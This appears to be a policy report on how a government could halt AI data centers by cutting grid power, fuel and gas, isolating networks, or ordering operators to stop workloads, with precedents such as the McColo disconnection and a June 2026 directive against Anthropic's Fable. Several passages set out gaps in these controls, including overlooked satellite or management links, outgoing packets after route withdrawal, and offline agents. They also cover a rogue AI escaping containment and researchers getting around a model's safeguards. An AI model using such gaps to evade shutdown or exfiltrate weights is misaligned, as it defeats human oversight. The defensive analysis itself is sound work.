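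Diesel engines that run for long below about 30 percent of their rating burn fuel incompletely, and deposits build up in the exhaust. For a 3 MW generator, that minimum is 0.9 MW, which the 1 MW remnant just meets. At 1 MW the generator would burn perhaps a fifth more fuel per kilowatt-hour than at full load, which cuts the 200 days to about 167. A single 130 kW rack would be far too small a load. The operator would have to add a dummy load, such as the heaters used to test generators, and would then burn almost as much fuel as with six racks. Only a smaller generator would avoid that waste. The engines would also need an oil change every few hundred hours, but with 40 of them the staff could service one while another ran.

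Cooling takes a larger share of the power when most of the site is off, because pumps and chillers that serve thousands of accelerators cannot all slow to one percent of their normal output. If the six racks needed 2 MW in total rather than 1 MW, the running time would halve.

| Assumptions for the six-rack remnant | Running time |
|---|---|
| 1 MW, all fuel available | 200 days |
| 1 MW, all fuel available, a fifth more fuel per kilowatt-hour | 167 days |
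| 1 MW, one of two generator yards | 100 days |
| 2 MW because of cooling, all fuel available | 100 days |
| 2 MW because of cooling, one of two yards | 50 days |
| 1 MW, a single generator's tank and no transfers | 5 days |

In practice, backup power therefore lasts weeks or months if the staff actively manage the fuel, and days if they do not. A grid cut limits how long a large training run can continue at the site, but not how long a small inference service can. The utility's meter reads zero in both cases, so the government needs other evidence to detect a small service that is still running.

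### Sites with full backup

On July 22, 2026, a large part of Northern Virginia's data center industry switched to backup power. A mechanical failure had knocked out a 230-kilovolt line, and data centers responded to the disturbance by disconnecting from the grid. PJM put the total drop in demand at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history and more than twice the size of the 2024 incident. The loss of the first 2,970 MW caused a voltage swing that led a second group of sites to switch to their generators. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the grid's reliability was not significantly harmed.

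As in 2024, the computers could keep running on backup power. The second wave suggests that abruptly cutting off a few large sites could also make neighboring sites switch to diesel. By the end of 2025, Virginia's permits covered more than 10,500 data center generators with a total capacity of 27 GW, according to Latitude Media.

### Accelerators without backup

Training runs can tolerate outages better than banks can, so some companies save money by going without batteries and generators. According to Meier and colleagues, AI training centers typically have no uninterruptible power supply (UPS) for their computers and rely on checkpoints. In an outage they lose the work done since the last checkpoint, which often costs less than buying batteries.

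Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta goes further. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the local grid is so reliable that the site can forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for its accelerators. Microsoft expects 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes of outage a year, at the cost of 99.9 percent availability. The racks draw about 140 kW each, close to those at the example site.

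At a site like this, a grid cut would stop the accelerators almost immediately, because the capacitors in a computer's power supply hold only enough energy for hundredths of a second. There would be no time to save a checkpoint, so all work since the last one would be lost.

Three details limit what the power cut would achieve. Microsoft's statement covers the accelerators but not the storage, network equipment or control machines, and operators usually keep storage on a UPS because it holds the checkpoints. The site also has some energy storage to smooth swings in its power use. A battery sized for brief swings would not last long under the full load, but an official planning a halt would want to know its capacity, which Microsoft does not give. Most importantly, Microsoft has linked the Atlanta site to its other AI data centers by a dedicated fiber network, so workloads can move among them.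 Cutting Atlanta's power would stop the accelerators there but leave those in Wisconsin running.

Some AI data centers have generators but no batteries for the accelerators, so a missing UPS does not prove that a site has no generators. At these sites, cutting grid power would stop the racks for a few minutes, and the operator could then restart them on diesel power and resume work from the last checkpoint.

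### Sites that make their own power

Some developers are building power plants next to their data centers instead of waiting for a grid connection. In July 2026, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge was tracking 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply and an announced capacity of 10.6 GW. A wider count by the research firm Cleanview found plans for at least some on-site power at 59 data centers, totaling about 90 GW. The energy investor Jigar Shah predicted that much of the capacity would never be built.

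Cutting grid power does not affect a data center with no grid connection. If a site uses both grid and on-site power, the cut removes only the grid's share, and the operator can keep running as many racks as its own plant can power. A site's power sources can also change over time. For example, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis began on mobile gas turbines and now has a grid connection.

However, these sites are not especially robust. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. A site that relies on its own plant can't draw on the hundreds of other power plants connected to a grid, so it has to keep spare turbines or accept more outages.

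Some data centers that run on gas turbines also have diesel generators as backup, and a government that wanted to halt one would have to shut off both. A Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, normally runs on gas turbines. When that supply failed on July 16, 2026, the site ran on diesel for almost 24 hours, during a period of dangerous wildfire smoke. A neighbor measured 60 decibels at the edge of his property, above the county's nighttime limit of 55, and left his home because of the fumes. According to *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (Williams, 2026), the director of Virginia's environmental agency told him that the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions".

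### What a government would have to add

If a site has its own power, the government needs at least one further measure. The four below are all technically simple, but they take anywhere from seconds to days.

| Measure | Time until the accelerators stop | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Order to keep the generators off, in force before the grid cut | About five minutes after the cut at the example site | Hard power-off unless staff shut the machines down first |
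| Stop on fuel deliveries | 48 hours at full load at the example site, and up to months for a remnant | Two days or more of noise and exhaust |
| Closing the gas supply | Minutes if gas is the only source of power | May interrupt other customers on the same pipe; slow to restore |
| Emergency power-off | Seconds for each room that has the control | Hard power-off of everything in the room, and loss of its cooling |

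An order to keep the generators off has to reach the site before the utility opens the breaker, because the engines start within seconds. When the order arrives, the staff switch the generators' controls from automatic to off. They can also use the notice to shut the computers down in an orderly way, so that the batteries never have to carry the full load. If the staff refuse, officials have to enter the site, and the generators will run in the meantime.

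The order should exempt equipment that protects people. According to DayZen LLC's filing, NorthTown plans 40 generators for the computers and two more of up to 1.75 MW for offices and life-safety systems, which normally include emergency lighting and fire alarms. A similar site could leave those two on and turn off all the others.

A government can stop fuel deliveries without access to the site, and can easily allow them again. At the example site, this has no effect for the first two days. After that it is effective against a large workload, because 100 MW takes about 170,000 gallons of diesel a day, or 21 tanker loads, and nobody can bring in that much fuel unnoticed. A workload cut to 1 MW needs only about 1,700 gallons a day, so one tanker that got through would keep it running for more than four days.

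Cutting off the gas supply works quickly because gas is hard to store. The pipeline operator shuts a valve at the station where it measures the site's gas, either remotely or by sending a crew. The gas left in the site's pipes lasts for minutes at most, and then the turbines stop unless they can also burn diesel. Separate diesel generators, as in Sterling, could still power the site. At a few sites, closing one valve could cut off both the normal and the backup fuel. For example, the California Energy Commission has reviewed a plan for a data center in San José whose emergency generators burn natural gas, so cutting off the gas would disable them too.

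Shutting off the gas affects other customers only if they share the data center's pipe. If the pipe also serves homes, the gas company has to send workers to each one to check the appliances and relight them, which can take days. If the site also has a grid connection, the utility should disconnect it before the gas is shut off, because otherwise the site's whole load would shift to the grid. High-temperature fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, can take many hours to restart from cold, and repeated cooling can damage them.

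Governments have even more control before a gas-powered site opens. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied fuel cells at Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned 2.5 GW campus. Axios reported that the decision could contribute to a years-long delay. Refusing a pipeline is much slower than closing a valve, but it doesn't interrupt a running workload.

Emergency power-off is the fastest and roughest measure. It is meant to protect firefighters from live equipment. The US National Electrical Code lets builders use less restrictive wiring methods in a computer room that meets certain conditions, one of which is a control that disconnects power to the computers and the room's dedicated air conditioning. The control must also disconnect all but very small UPS batteries in the room from their load. Because it cuts the power between the sources and the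 machines, it stops the computers even while the generators outside are running.

Many data centers lack the control. Builders who follow the ordinary wiring rules do not need one, and the code lets some critical sites rely on trained staff and an approved shutdown procedure instead. Operators often prefer these alternatives because one mistaken press can shut down a whole room. Where the control exists, it may cover only one room or zone, so stopping all of the example site's racks could take several people in several places. They would also need to know whether it disconnects any batteries inside the racks. Using the control cuts power to storage in the same room as well as to the accelerators, which can corrupt records that investigators want. Electricians then have to inspect and reset the breakers before anyone can turn the room back on.

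### US emergency orders on backup generators

In 2026 the US government repeatedly authorized grid operators to control data centers' backup generators, though to make them run rather than to stop them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the first order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, on January 24, during Winter Storm Fern. It authorized ERCOT to direct data centers and other large sites to run their backup generation as a last resort before or while utilities cut off customers. The order covers generators, batteries and other backup sources, whether or not they can feed the grid. It estimates that "tens of gigawatts" of backup capacity were available nationwide.

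The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists thirteen orders of this kind issued by mid-November, four of which the department had extended. Seven of the thirteen went to PJM, three to Duke Energy utilities, two to Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in a band of central states, and one to ERCOT. Most lasted from one day to about a week. The latest, for PJM, ran from October 13 through October 16.

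PJM came close to using its powers during a heat wave in early July. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended an order from three days earlier, records that conditions on the evening of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the generators. Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* reports that PJM told data centers and other large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. By late July, neither PJM nor Southwest Power Pool had used the authority to move customers to backup power.

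An order to halt workloads could reuse parts of these orders, though they don't restrict workloads themselves. They exempt generators that serve a critical need, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centers and water treatment plants. They also give the site time for an "orderly ramp down" when the emergency ends. Within one day of directing backup resources to operate, PJM must give the department a list of all of them.

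The orders rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary require the generation and delivery of electricity during a shortage or similar emergency. A government that wanted generators shut off because of what was running on the accelerators would probably need a different legal authority.

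## Cutting the network connections

Network isolation cuts a site's data links to the outside while its machines stay powered. Batteries and generators don't delay it, so it can work within minutes even at a site with its own power plant. But it stops only activity that needs an outside connection, so a training run with its data on site can continue.

### How a data center reaches the outside

Fiber-optic cables usually enter a data center underground at two or more separate points, so that a single digging accident can't cut them all. They end in a meet-me room, where carriers, the companies that transport data between places, keep their equipment. Short cables called cross-connects join that equipment to the operator's edge routers, which direct traffic in and out of the building. A carrier's fiber typically runs from the meet-me room to a carrier hotel, a building where many networks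 have equipment. Some carrier hotels also house an internet exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another.

A site can have many more links than entrances. One cable can hold hundreds of fibers, and one fiber can carry dozens of separate signals on different colors of light, each for a different customer. The example site's two entrances might contain links from four carriers, direct connections to a few large customers, and private lines to the operator's other data centers.

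Major content providers often bypass public exchange points with private fiber and even private undersea cables, according to *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND. Some operators lease dark fiber, which comes without any equipment, and attach their own lasers, so the fiber's owner has no router on which to stop the traffic. Private networks like the one that joins Microsoft's Atlanta site to its other AI data centers can keep working after a site loses its public internet service.

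Many operators also keep a management link separate from the main network, so that engineers can still reach a router that has failed. This link may be a low-capacity line from another carrier, a cellular modem or a satellite terminal.

### Withdrawing the routes

Carriers can isolate a site by changing how their routers handle its traffic, without physically disconnecting the fiber. This is called logical isolation.

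The internet consists of many separately run networks, which engineers call autonomous systems. Each carrier runs at least one, and a large AI company usually has its own. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbors which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, they can reach. A data center's edge routers announce its prefixes to its carriers, the carriers pass the announcements on, and within minutes routers around the world have a path to the site. If the carriers withdraw the announcements, those routers switch to another path if one exists and otherwise discard traffic addressed to the site.

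Egypt's government used this method on the whole country during the protests of January 2011. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella et al.) reconstructed the shutdown from public routing records. At 20:00 GMT on January 27, 2,928 Egyptian prefixes were visible to the rest of the world. Starting at 22:12, about 2,500 disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 23:30 only 176 were left. Andree Toonk, who founded the monitoring service BGPmon, told IT World Canada that the work probably took minutes and needed only simple configuration changes to core routers. On February 2, more than five days later, over 2,500 prefixes reappeared in under half an hour.

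Egypt was easy to disconnect because a few large providers handled its international traffic and most of the undersea cables led to one exchange building. The shutdown still had gaps. One provider's 83 prefixes stayed up until January 31, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange and major banks. Some of the state provider's prefixes remained reachable through foreign carriers, and a few may have switched to them after the main cut. The small number of routes in IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses, hardly changed.

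Dainotti and colleagues also found that some networks could still send packets after their routes were withdrawn. Withdrawal removes the path to a network, but its machines may still be able to send data out unless someone also blocks outgoing traffic. Ordinary file transfers fail because the sender never receives the acknowledgments it needs, but a program that doesn't wait for replies could still send data out. Withdrawing the routes would therefore cut off a model's users, but it would be a poor way to keep the weights from leaving the data center.

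A large operator could also defeat the withdrawal unintentionally. If it announces the same prefixes from several data centers, traffic for the isolated site enters its network elsewhere and arrives over a private line. Users might notice only a slight delay, even though the carriers had fully complied with the order.

### Filtering the traffic

Carriers can instead leave the routes in place and discard the packets. A filter on their routers drops traffic to and from the site's addresses and can make exceptions for chosen users. Filtering takes more preparation than withdrawing the routes.

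Iran's shutdown on January 8, 2026 relied mainly on filtering. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reports that the state telecom company began withdrawing its IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC, but these normally carry less than 1 percent of the traffic into Iran. The main cut began at 16:30. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* reports that traffic fell by nearly 90 percent in the first half hour and reached effectively zero around 18:45. Throughout, about 98 percent of the country's addresses in IPv4, the older format, stayed visible in global routing. Madory explains that withdrawing the IPv4 routes would have made Iran completely unreachable, whereas filtering let the authorities give selected people full access.

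The exceptions to Iran's January 2026 shutdown did not work well at first. The country's domestic network, which is supposed to function when Iran is cut off, went down, and so did the SIM cards that are exempt from blocking. Both had stayed up during a shutdown in 2025. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) cites an assessment that the authorities had acted in a rush. A hurried filter around a data center could likewise cut off a hospital that shares the building, or the engineers who are supposed to shut the machines down.

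Iran cut itself off from the internet again on February 28, after US and Israeli attacks began. Cloudflare (2026) recorded that traffic partially returned 87 days later, on May 26, peaking at 40 percent of the year's maximum. IPv6 was still effectively absent, more than four months after the January withdrawal. The length of these shutdowns was a political choice, since routes can return within an hour, as they did in Egypt.

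Governments usually act through the carriers they license. Vodafone, an international mobile carrier, says its operating licenses require it to follow lawful shutdown orders. In Uganda, the regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access from 18:00 on January 13, 2026, shortly before the result of a presidential election. Traffic at the country's exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, according to Cloudflare. Access partly returned on January 17, and the regulator announced full restoration on January 26.

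Governments often order internet shutdowns. Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record. Vodafone argues that blanket shutdowns are never proportionate, but accepts that narrow, time-limited restrictions may be justified in exceptional circumstances, with written orders and independent oversight. A government can use the same contacts and many of the same commands to isolate one data center, which harms far fewer people than cutting off a country.

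### Closing the ports and unplugging the fiber

To cut off a single site, a carrier can disable the port on its router that faces the data center, which is simpler than withdrawal or filtering. This takes one command per link and stops all traffic on that link in both directions, whatever addresses the packets use. The data center's operator could do the same on its own edge routers and close every link from one place, but the government would then depend on the operator's honesty and the security of its software.

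Physical disconnection removes that dependence. Technicians in the meet-me room unplug the cross-connects and take the cables away or lock the cabinets, so no command can restore the link. Dainotti and colleagues describe the need for people on site as a drawback when the equipment is spread over a wide area, but at a single data center most of it is in one or two rooms. Field crews can also open a cable joint outside the building, which takes longer to do and to repair.

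The times below are typical estimates, counted from the moment the order reaches the people who have to act.

| Measure | Who acts | Time to take effect | Undoing it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Every carrier, or the operator | Minutes | Minutes | Outgoing packets and private lines |
| Filtering traffic | Every carrier, or the operator | Minutes if rules are ready, otherwise hours | Minutes | Addresses missing from the filter |
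| Disabling ports | Every carrier, or the operator | Minutes | Minutes | Links missing from the list |
| Unplugging cross-connects | Technicians in the meet-me room | Minutes on site, hours if they have to travel | Minutes to hours, with testing | Cables that bypass the room, and wireless links |
| Opening a cable joint outside | A field crew from the cable's owner | Hours | Hours to a day | Other cables, wireless links, and harm to neighbors on the same cable |

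Disabling ports and unplugging cross-connects work well together. Carriers can disable the ports within minutes, from offices they staff day and night, while technicians travel to the building to unplug the cross-connects, which makes the disconnection harder to reverse. Both methods are more selective than cutting the whole cable. Cross-connects normally have labels and records that show which customer they serve, so technicians can unplug an AI company's connection and leave a bank's alone. If a cloud provider mixes its customers' traffic on the same links, technicians can't separate it in the meet-me room, and the provider has to do so in its own network.

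### Links that are easy to miss

An order to "the carriers" covers only the links that somebody has listed. The operator has the most complete list, but even that may omit lines that tenants or contractors ordered themselves.

| Link | Who can close it | Why an order may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service | Each carrier | Tenants may have their own carriers |
| Direct lines to customers and cloud companies | Operator, customer or carrier | They may never touch the public internet |
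| Private fiber to the operator's other sites | Operator, or the fiber's owner by unplugging it | Public routing records do not show it |
| Management link | Operator, and the carrier that supplies it | It is small, separate and often cellular |
| Lines for cooling, power and security equipment | Building staff or outside contractors | The network team may not manage them |
| Satellite terminal | Satellite company, or staff at the site | It needs no fiber and no local carrier |

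Ordering a country's own carriers to disconnect does not cut its satellite links. In Libya in 2011, the government withdrew 12 of the 13 address prefixes registered to the country, but a prefix belonging to a foreign satellite company stayed up. Traffic over the satellite collapsed anyway, and Dainotti and colleagues suspect that the government jammed the signal. Starlink, the American satellite service, has operated in Iran for more than three years without a license. Norway and the United States share responsibility for Starlink's registration, and Madory reports that a United Nations radio board urged Norway to have the company disable its terminals in Iran. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service continued. Finding satellite links is easier for a host government at one known site, because an inspector can check the roof for dishes.

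A slow link is enough to keep a model in service. Suppose the example site has a forgotten satellite terminal that can upload 10 megabits per second. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so the terminal could send roughly 200 of them every second. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, so missing the terminal would matter much more for stopping the service than for containing the weights. The link is also more than fast enough for someone abroad to send commands to the machines.

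### What stops and what continues inside

Cutting every network connection immediately stops users from reaching the models on the site. Remote staff lose contact with the machines, and agents can no longer send emails or make payments. Nobody can copy weights out over the network, although a person could still carry them out on a drive.

Cutting the network connections also disrupts training spread over several sites. In one common arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data, and the sites regularly exchange their results. When one site is cut off, the exchange fails and the whole run stalls. The recovery software may then restart the run from the last checkpoint on the remaining sites. If the isolated site has a checkpoint and its own scheduler, it could restart too. Isolating one of two equal sites might therefore turn one run into two, each at about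 half the original speed. If the model is split between the sites, neither half is useful alone.

A training run confined to one site needs very little from the outside network. A collection of 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes up about 120 terabytes at four bytes each, which is modest for a large AI site. Operators normally copy the data in before the run starts, because fetching it during the run could leave expensive accelerators idle if the connection slowed or failed. Much recent training also has models practice on tasks such as writing code, with software on the same site checking the results. This can also continue without an outside connection, unless the tasks involve searching the live web.

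AI agents can keep working after the network is cut if both their model and the programs that carry out its requests run inside the data center. They could write and test software, exchange messages and store their results. An agent whose program runs on a server abroad would lose access to its model.

Infected computers in Egypt behaved much like these two kinds of agents. Some carried Conficker, a worm that searched for new victims by itself, and Dainotti and colleagues could see part of that searching continue during the shutdown. Others belonged to a botnet, a group of infected computers that take orders from a control server. When a botnet began a coordinated worldwide scan on January 31, the Egyptian machines apparently took no part because the orders could not reach them. They joined the scan two days later, when the country reconnected. Agents could similarly send a backlog of messages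 and payments once a site's links return, so a government that plans to lift an isolation order should have someone clear the queues first.

Some workloads will fail once isolated, because software often depends on outside services to look up addresses, check licenses or confirm a user's identity. A well-prepared operator keeps copies of these services inside the building. Without them, the work might stop in an hour or run until the next scheduled license check, and the government would have no good way to predict which.

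An isolated site can also keep training for as long as it has electricity and working hardware. Isolation is better suited to cases where the danger is what a model does to the outside world, or that it escapes.

### Losing the operator's remote control

The links that carry users' requests often carry the operator's commands too. Cutting them can leave the machines running with nobody outside the building able to send a shutdown command.

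On October 4, 2021, Facebook cut the network between its own data centers. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, explains that commands issued during routine maintenance caused the disconnection, which halted the company's services for about six hours. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that to outsiders it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centers at once. Facebook's internal tools depended on the same network. According to *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), the backup management network was also down, so engineers had to travel to the data centers and get through physical security before they could work on the equipment.

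Power use at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts during the outage because the machines, though still on, were no longer handling user requests. An isolated AI site that had been answering questions would probably show a similar drop, while one running a local training job would draw as much power as before. The utility's meter could therefore help an official tell which kind of work the site was doing when it was cut off.

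The Canadian carrier Rogers had a comparable failure on July 8, 2022, when a configuration error overwhelmed its core routers. More than 12 million customers lost service in an outage that lasted about 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). BIV, a Vancouver business newspaper, reports from the same assessment that the company's operations center and important remote sites had no backup connections from other carriers. That limited access to the failed equipment, and Rogers had to send staff out in person.

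Both companies wanted to restore their networks quickly. A host government that isolates a foreign company's data center may have to deal with staff who can replace a broken machine but have no authority to cancel jobs. Local controls should keep the cooling and power equipment running, but the specialists who normally watch for faults may be in another country. Cutting the connections as a first step toward a shutdown therefore makes it harder to arrange an orderly one.

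There are two main ways to keep an orderly shutdown possible when carriers cut a data center's connections. The operator can send people with the necessary access to the site before the carriers close the links, which takes hours or days if they live abroad. Or the carriers can leave one management link open and filter it so that only a named control room can use it, with an official watching the traffic. But anyone who has stolen the operator's credentials could get in through that link, and small amounts of data could leave through it. In a suspected AI escape, it would be safer to close every link and rely on people in the building.

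### The disconnection of McColo

The closest precedent for isolating a single data center under suspicion is the disconnection of McColo, a small hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Criminals rented those servers to control botnets that sent more than 75 percent of the world's daily spam, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, spent four months collecting evidence from security companies and took it to McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. The carriers acted on the evidence without a government order. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) credits Krebs with the disconnection.

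McColo went offline at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on November 11, 2008, and spam fell at once, though estimates of the drop vary. The security company IronPort told Computerworld that spam had fallen 41 percent. Claburn cites a fall from 30.1 messages a second the month before to 11.9, about 60 percent. *Another one bytes the dust* (2008), by Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spammers, also gives about 60 percent and explains that some companies saw a smaller change because their filters had removed most botnet spam before they counted it.

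Four days later, a company that resold capacity from Telia, a European carrier, reconnected McColo through a Telia site in San Jose. Telia canceled the service within hours, but by then the botnets had resumed sending spam. McColo's servers had kept running, and nothing prevented it from buying a new connection. An isolation order would therefore have to forbid every carrier and reseller in the country from connecting the site, including those that have never served it. Physical measures would help, because a new carrier would have to bring its own cable into a guarded building.

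Spam began to rise again after two weeks and regained its old level after four months. Spamhaus reported that some control servers were already moving to Russia. Google's researchers, whom Martin cites, thought spammers were building sturdier botnets or running them below capacity to avoid attention. Isolation had halted McColo, but the activity it hosted needed only modest servers, which were easy to rent elsewhere. An operator of a large AI model would have more trouble finding thousands of spare accelerators, but a finished model may need only one rack, which would be much easier to find.

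Spamhaus also expected that the disconnection had set back any police investigation of McColo's customers. When a site's traffic stops, investigators who were watching it lose that source of evidence, and the people under investigation learn that something is wrong.

### Isolating one site and shutting down the internet

Vermeer's RAND paper considers the much harder problem of stopping an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. It assesses three things the United States might do alone and at short notice: shut down the global internet, set off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, or release specialized AI tools against the rogue system. It concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

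The paper examines three ways to shut down the internet. One is to have the largest carriers withdraw all their routes at once. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the changes. Another is to disable the domain name system, which translates names, such as website names, into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run its 13 root servers are American. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

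Vermeer judges that physically disconnecting the internet worldwide is infeasible. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but other routes would remain. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

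The paper excludes local measures such as isolating part of a network or cutting a data center's power. It suggests that authorities who can identify specific targets would probably have better options that do less harm to everyone else. Most of the obstacles it describes come from the number of links and countries involved, and both numbers are much smaller for a single known site. The example site has two fiber entrances and perhaps a dozen links. The carriers that serve it have equipment in the host country, and most hold licenses there. Officials can inspect the building while keeping their own telephone and internet service.

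Physical disconnection also addresses Vermeer's main doubt about changing the routing, that a capable AI system might find paths engineers had overlooked. No software can send data through an unplugged cable, which leaves the risks from wireless equipment and from people. But if a copy of the system has already left the site, isolating the original does not affect the copy, and the government may face the global problem that Vermeer found no reliable way to solve.

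## Ordering the operator to stop the workloads

Cutting the grid supply or the network links can leave workloads running for days or longer. The operator can end them with a few commands, often within minutes, and can stop one workload without affecting the others. Ordering the operator to do so is therefore the most precise way to halt a data center, but it also depends the most on people complying.

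### Who controls what

"Operator" can refer to three kinds of company. A model developer trains the model and manages its users. A cloud company runs the machines and rents them out. A building owner supplies the space, power and cooling. One large technology company may do all of this at a site, but a developer can also rent machines from a cloud company in another country, housed in a building that someone else owns.

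The companies involved in running a data center know different amounts about its workloads. The developer knows which job is training which model. The cloud company knows which customer is using which machines, but it may not be able to tell what the machines are computing if the customer encrypts the data. The building owner sees little more than the power draw of each circuit. If a government can give orders only to the building owner, the narrowest order it can give is to switch off racks.

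The table lists six possible orders, from narrowest to widest. The times are rough estimates for a well-prepared company, counted from when its staff start work.

| Action | Who usually holds the control | Time | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block some users | Model developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Minutes, if records already show who is in the group | The model for everyone else, and all training |
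| Withdraw a model | Model developer, and each cloud company that resells it | Minutes to hours | Other models, all training and any internal use |
| Stop all inference | Model developer or cloud company | Minutes to an hour | Training, and the same models at other sites |
| Cancel training jobs | Model developer, or the cloud company by taking back the machines | Seconds to minutes | Inference, and idle machines that can start again |
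| Shut down machines | Cloud company, or a developer that runs its own machines | Up to an hour for a whole site | Storage, network equipment and the controllers that can restart the machines |
| Switch off racks | Cloud company remotely, or building owner at the breakers | Minutes remotely, hours by hand | Cooling, equipment on other circuits, and other sites |

### Stopping a service

The developer can block some users by changing the rules that filter requests before they reach the model. A rule can block an account, a company, a billing country or a range of internet addresses, but it can use only facts the developer has on record. Internet addresses show roughly where users are, so a developer can quickly block most people in one country, although some will get around the block by routing their traffic through another. Blocking people by nationality is much harder because few services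 check passports.

Withdrawing a model removes it from the service's list of available models. The machines stay on, and the developer can load a different model onto them, so the site's electricity meter may show almost no change. If cloud companies also sell access to the model, each of them has to withdraw it too. Large services usually introduce changes to a few servers at a time, because a mistake made everywhere at once can take down the whole service, as happened at Facebook in 2021. Staff can skip that precaution in an emergency, at some risk to the other models.

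To stop all inference, staff shut down the programs that run the models. Scheduling software such as Kubernetes keeps a set number of copies of each program running and replaces any that stop, so staff have to set that number to zero instead of stopping the copies one by one. By default, Kubernetes then gives each copy 30 seconds to finish its work.

An order to stop inference has to specify where it applies. If it covers only the example site, the developer's software will probably send users' requests to another site, and users may notice nothing worse than slower answers. The order also has to define inference. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks, the model uses inference to produce its attempts, so a ban on all inference would also stop this training, while a ban only on answering customers would let it continue.

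### Stopping the training and the machines

The developer's staff can cancel a training job through the scheduler. Slurm, for example, signals the job's programs to exit, waits 30 seconds by default and then kills them. That wait is too short to save a two-terabyte checkpoint, which takes about 100 seconds. If the government wants to preserve the model's latest state, the staff should save it before cancelling the job, or lengthen the wait.

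If the example site saves a checkpoint every hour, a cancellation without a final save loses half an hour of work on average, or 21,600 accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, that is about $65,000. Leaving the same accelerators idle for a day would cost $3.1 million, so the length of the halt matters far more to the developer than how abruptly it begins.

After the staff cancel a job, recovery software can treat the cancellation as a fault and restart the job, or a researcher can submit it again. So the staff also have to close the queue and withdraw permission to start new jobs.

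Shutting down the machines makes an accidental restart less likely. In NVIDIA's current design, each machine in a rack holds four accelerators, so the example site has 10,800 machines. Staff would send the shutdown command over the management network in batches so that the cooling and power equipment can adjust to the falling load. Batches of 500 machines, two minutes apart, would take about 45 minutes. But the small controller on each machine stays on, so anyone with access to the management network can turn the machine on again.

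Switching off the racks removes power from those controllers too. If technicians have to do it by hand and need two minutes per rack, the 600 racks take 20 hours of work, or two hours for a team of ten. They can save time by opening a breaker that feeds a whole row, but it might also feed another customer's machines. Some racks contain batteries that the technicians have to disconnect separately. The coolant should keep flowing for a few minutes after the power goes off, because the chips are still hot.

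### The June 2026 directive

The best-documented order to an AI company led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards and got Fable to identify software flaws. Amazon told the US government on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

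| Time on June 12 (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1:00 p.m. | An official phones and gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out, with Fable still available |
| 5:21 p.m. | A written directive arrives |
| 9:59 p.m. | A user who is testing Fable every minute loses access |

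The 90-minute deadline was given in the phone call, not in the directive. An Anthropic source told Axios that the caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. The company waited for a written order and then took more than four and a half hours to comply. The programmer Simon Willison timed the cutoff with a script that repeatedly sent Fable a one-word greeting. The script logged a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error a minute later (Willison, 2026).

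Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the directive as an export control that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from using two models. Everyone lost access because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time.

The government seems to have expected this. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of a call that evening between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When Amodei said the order meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

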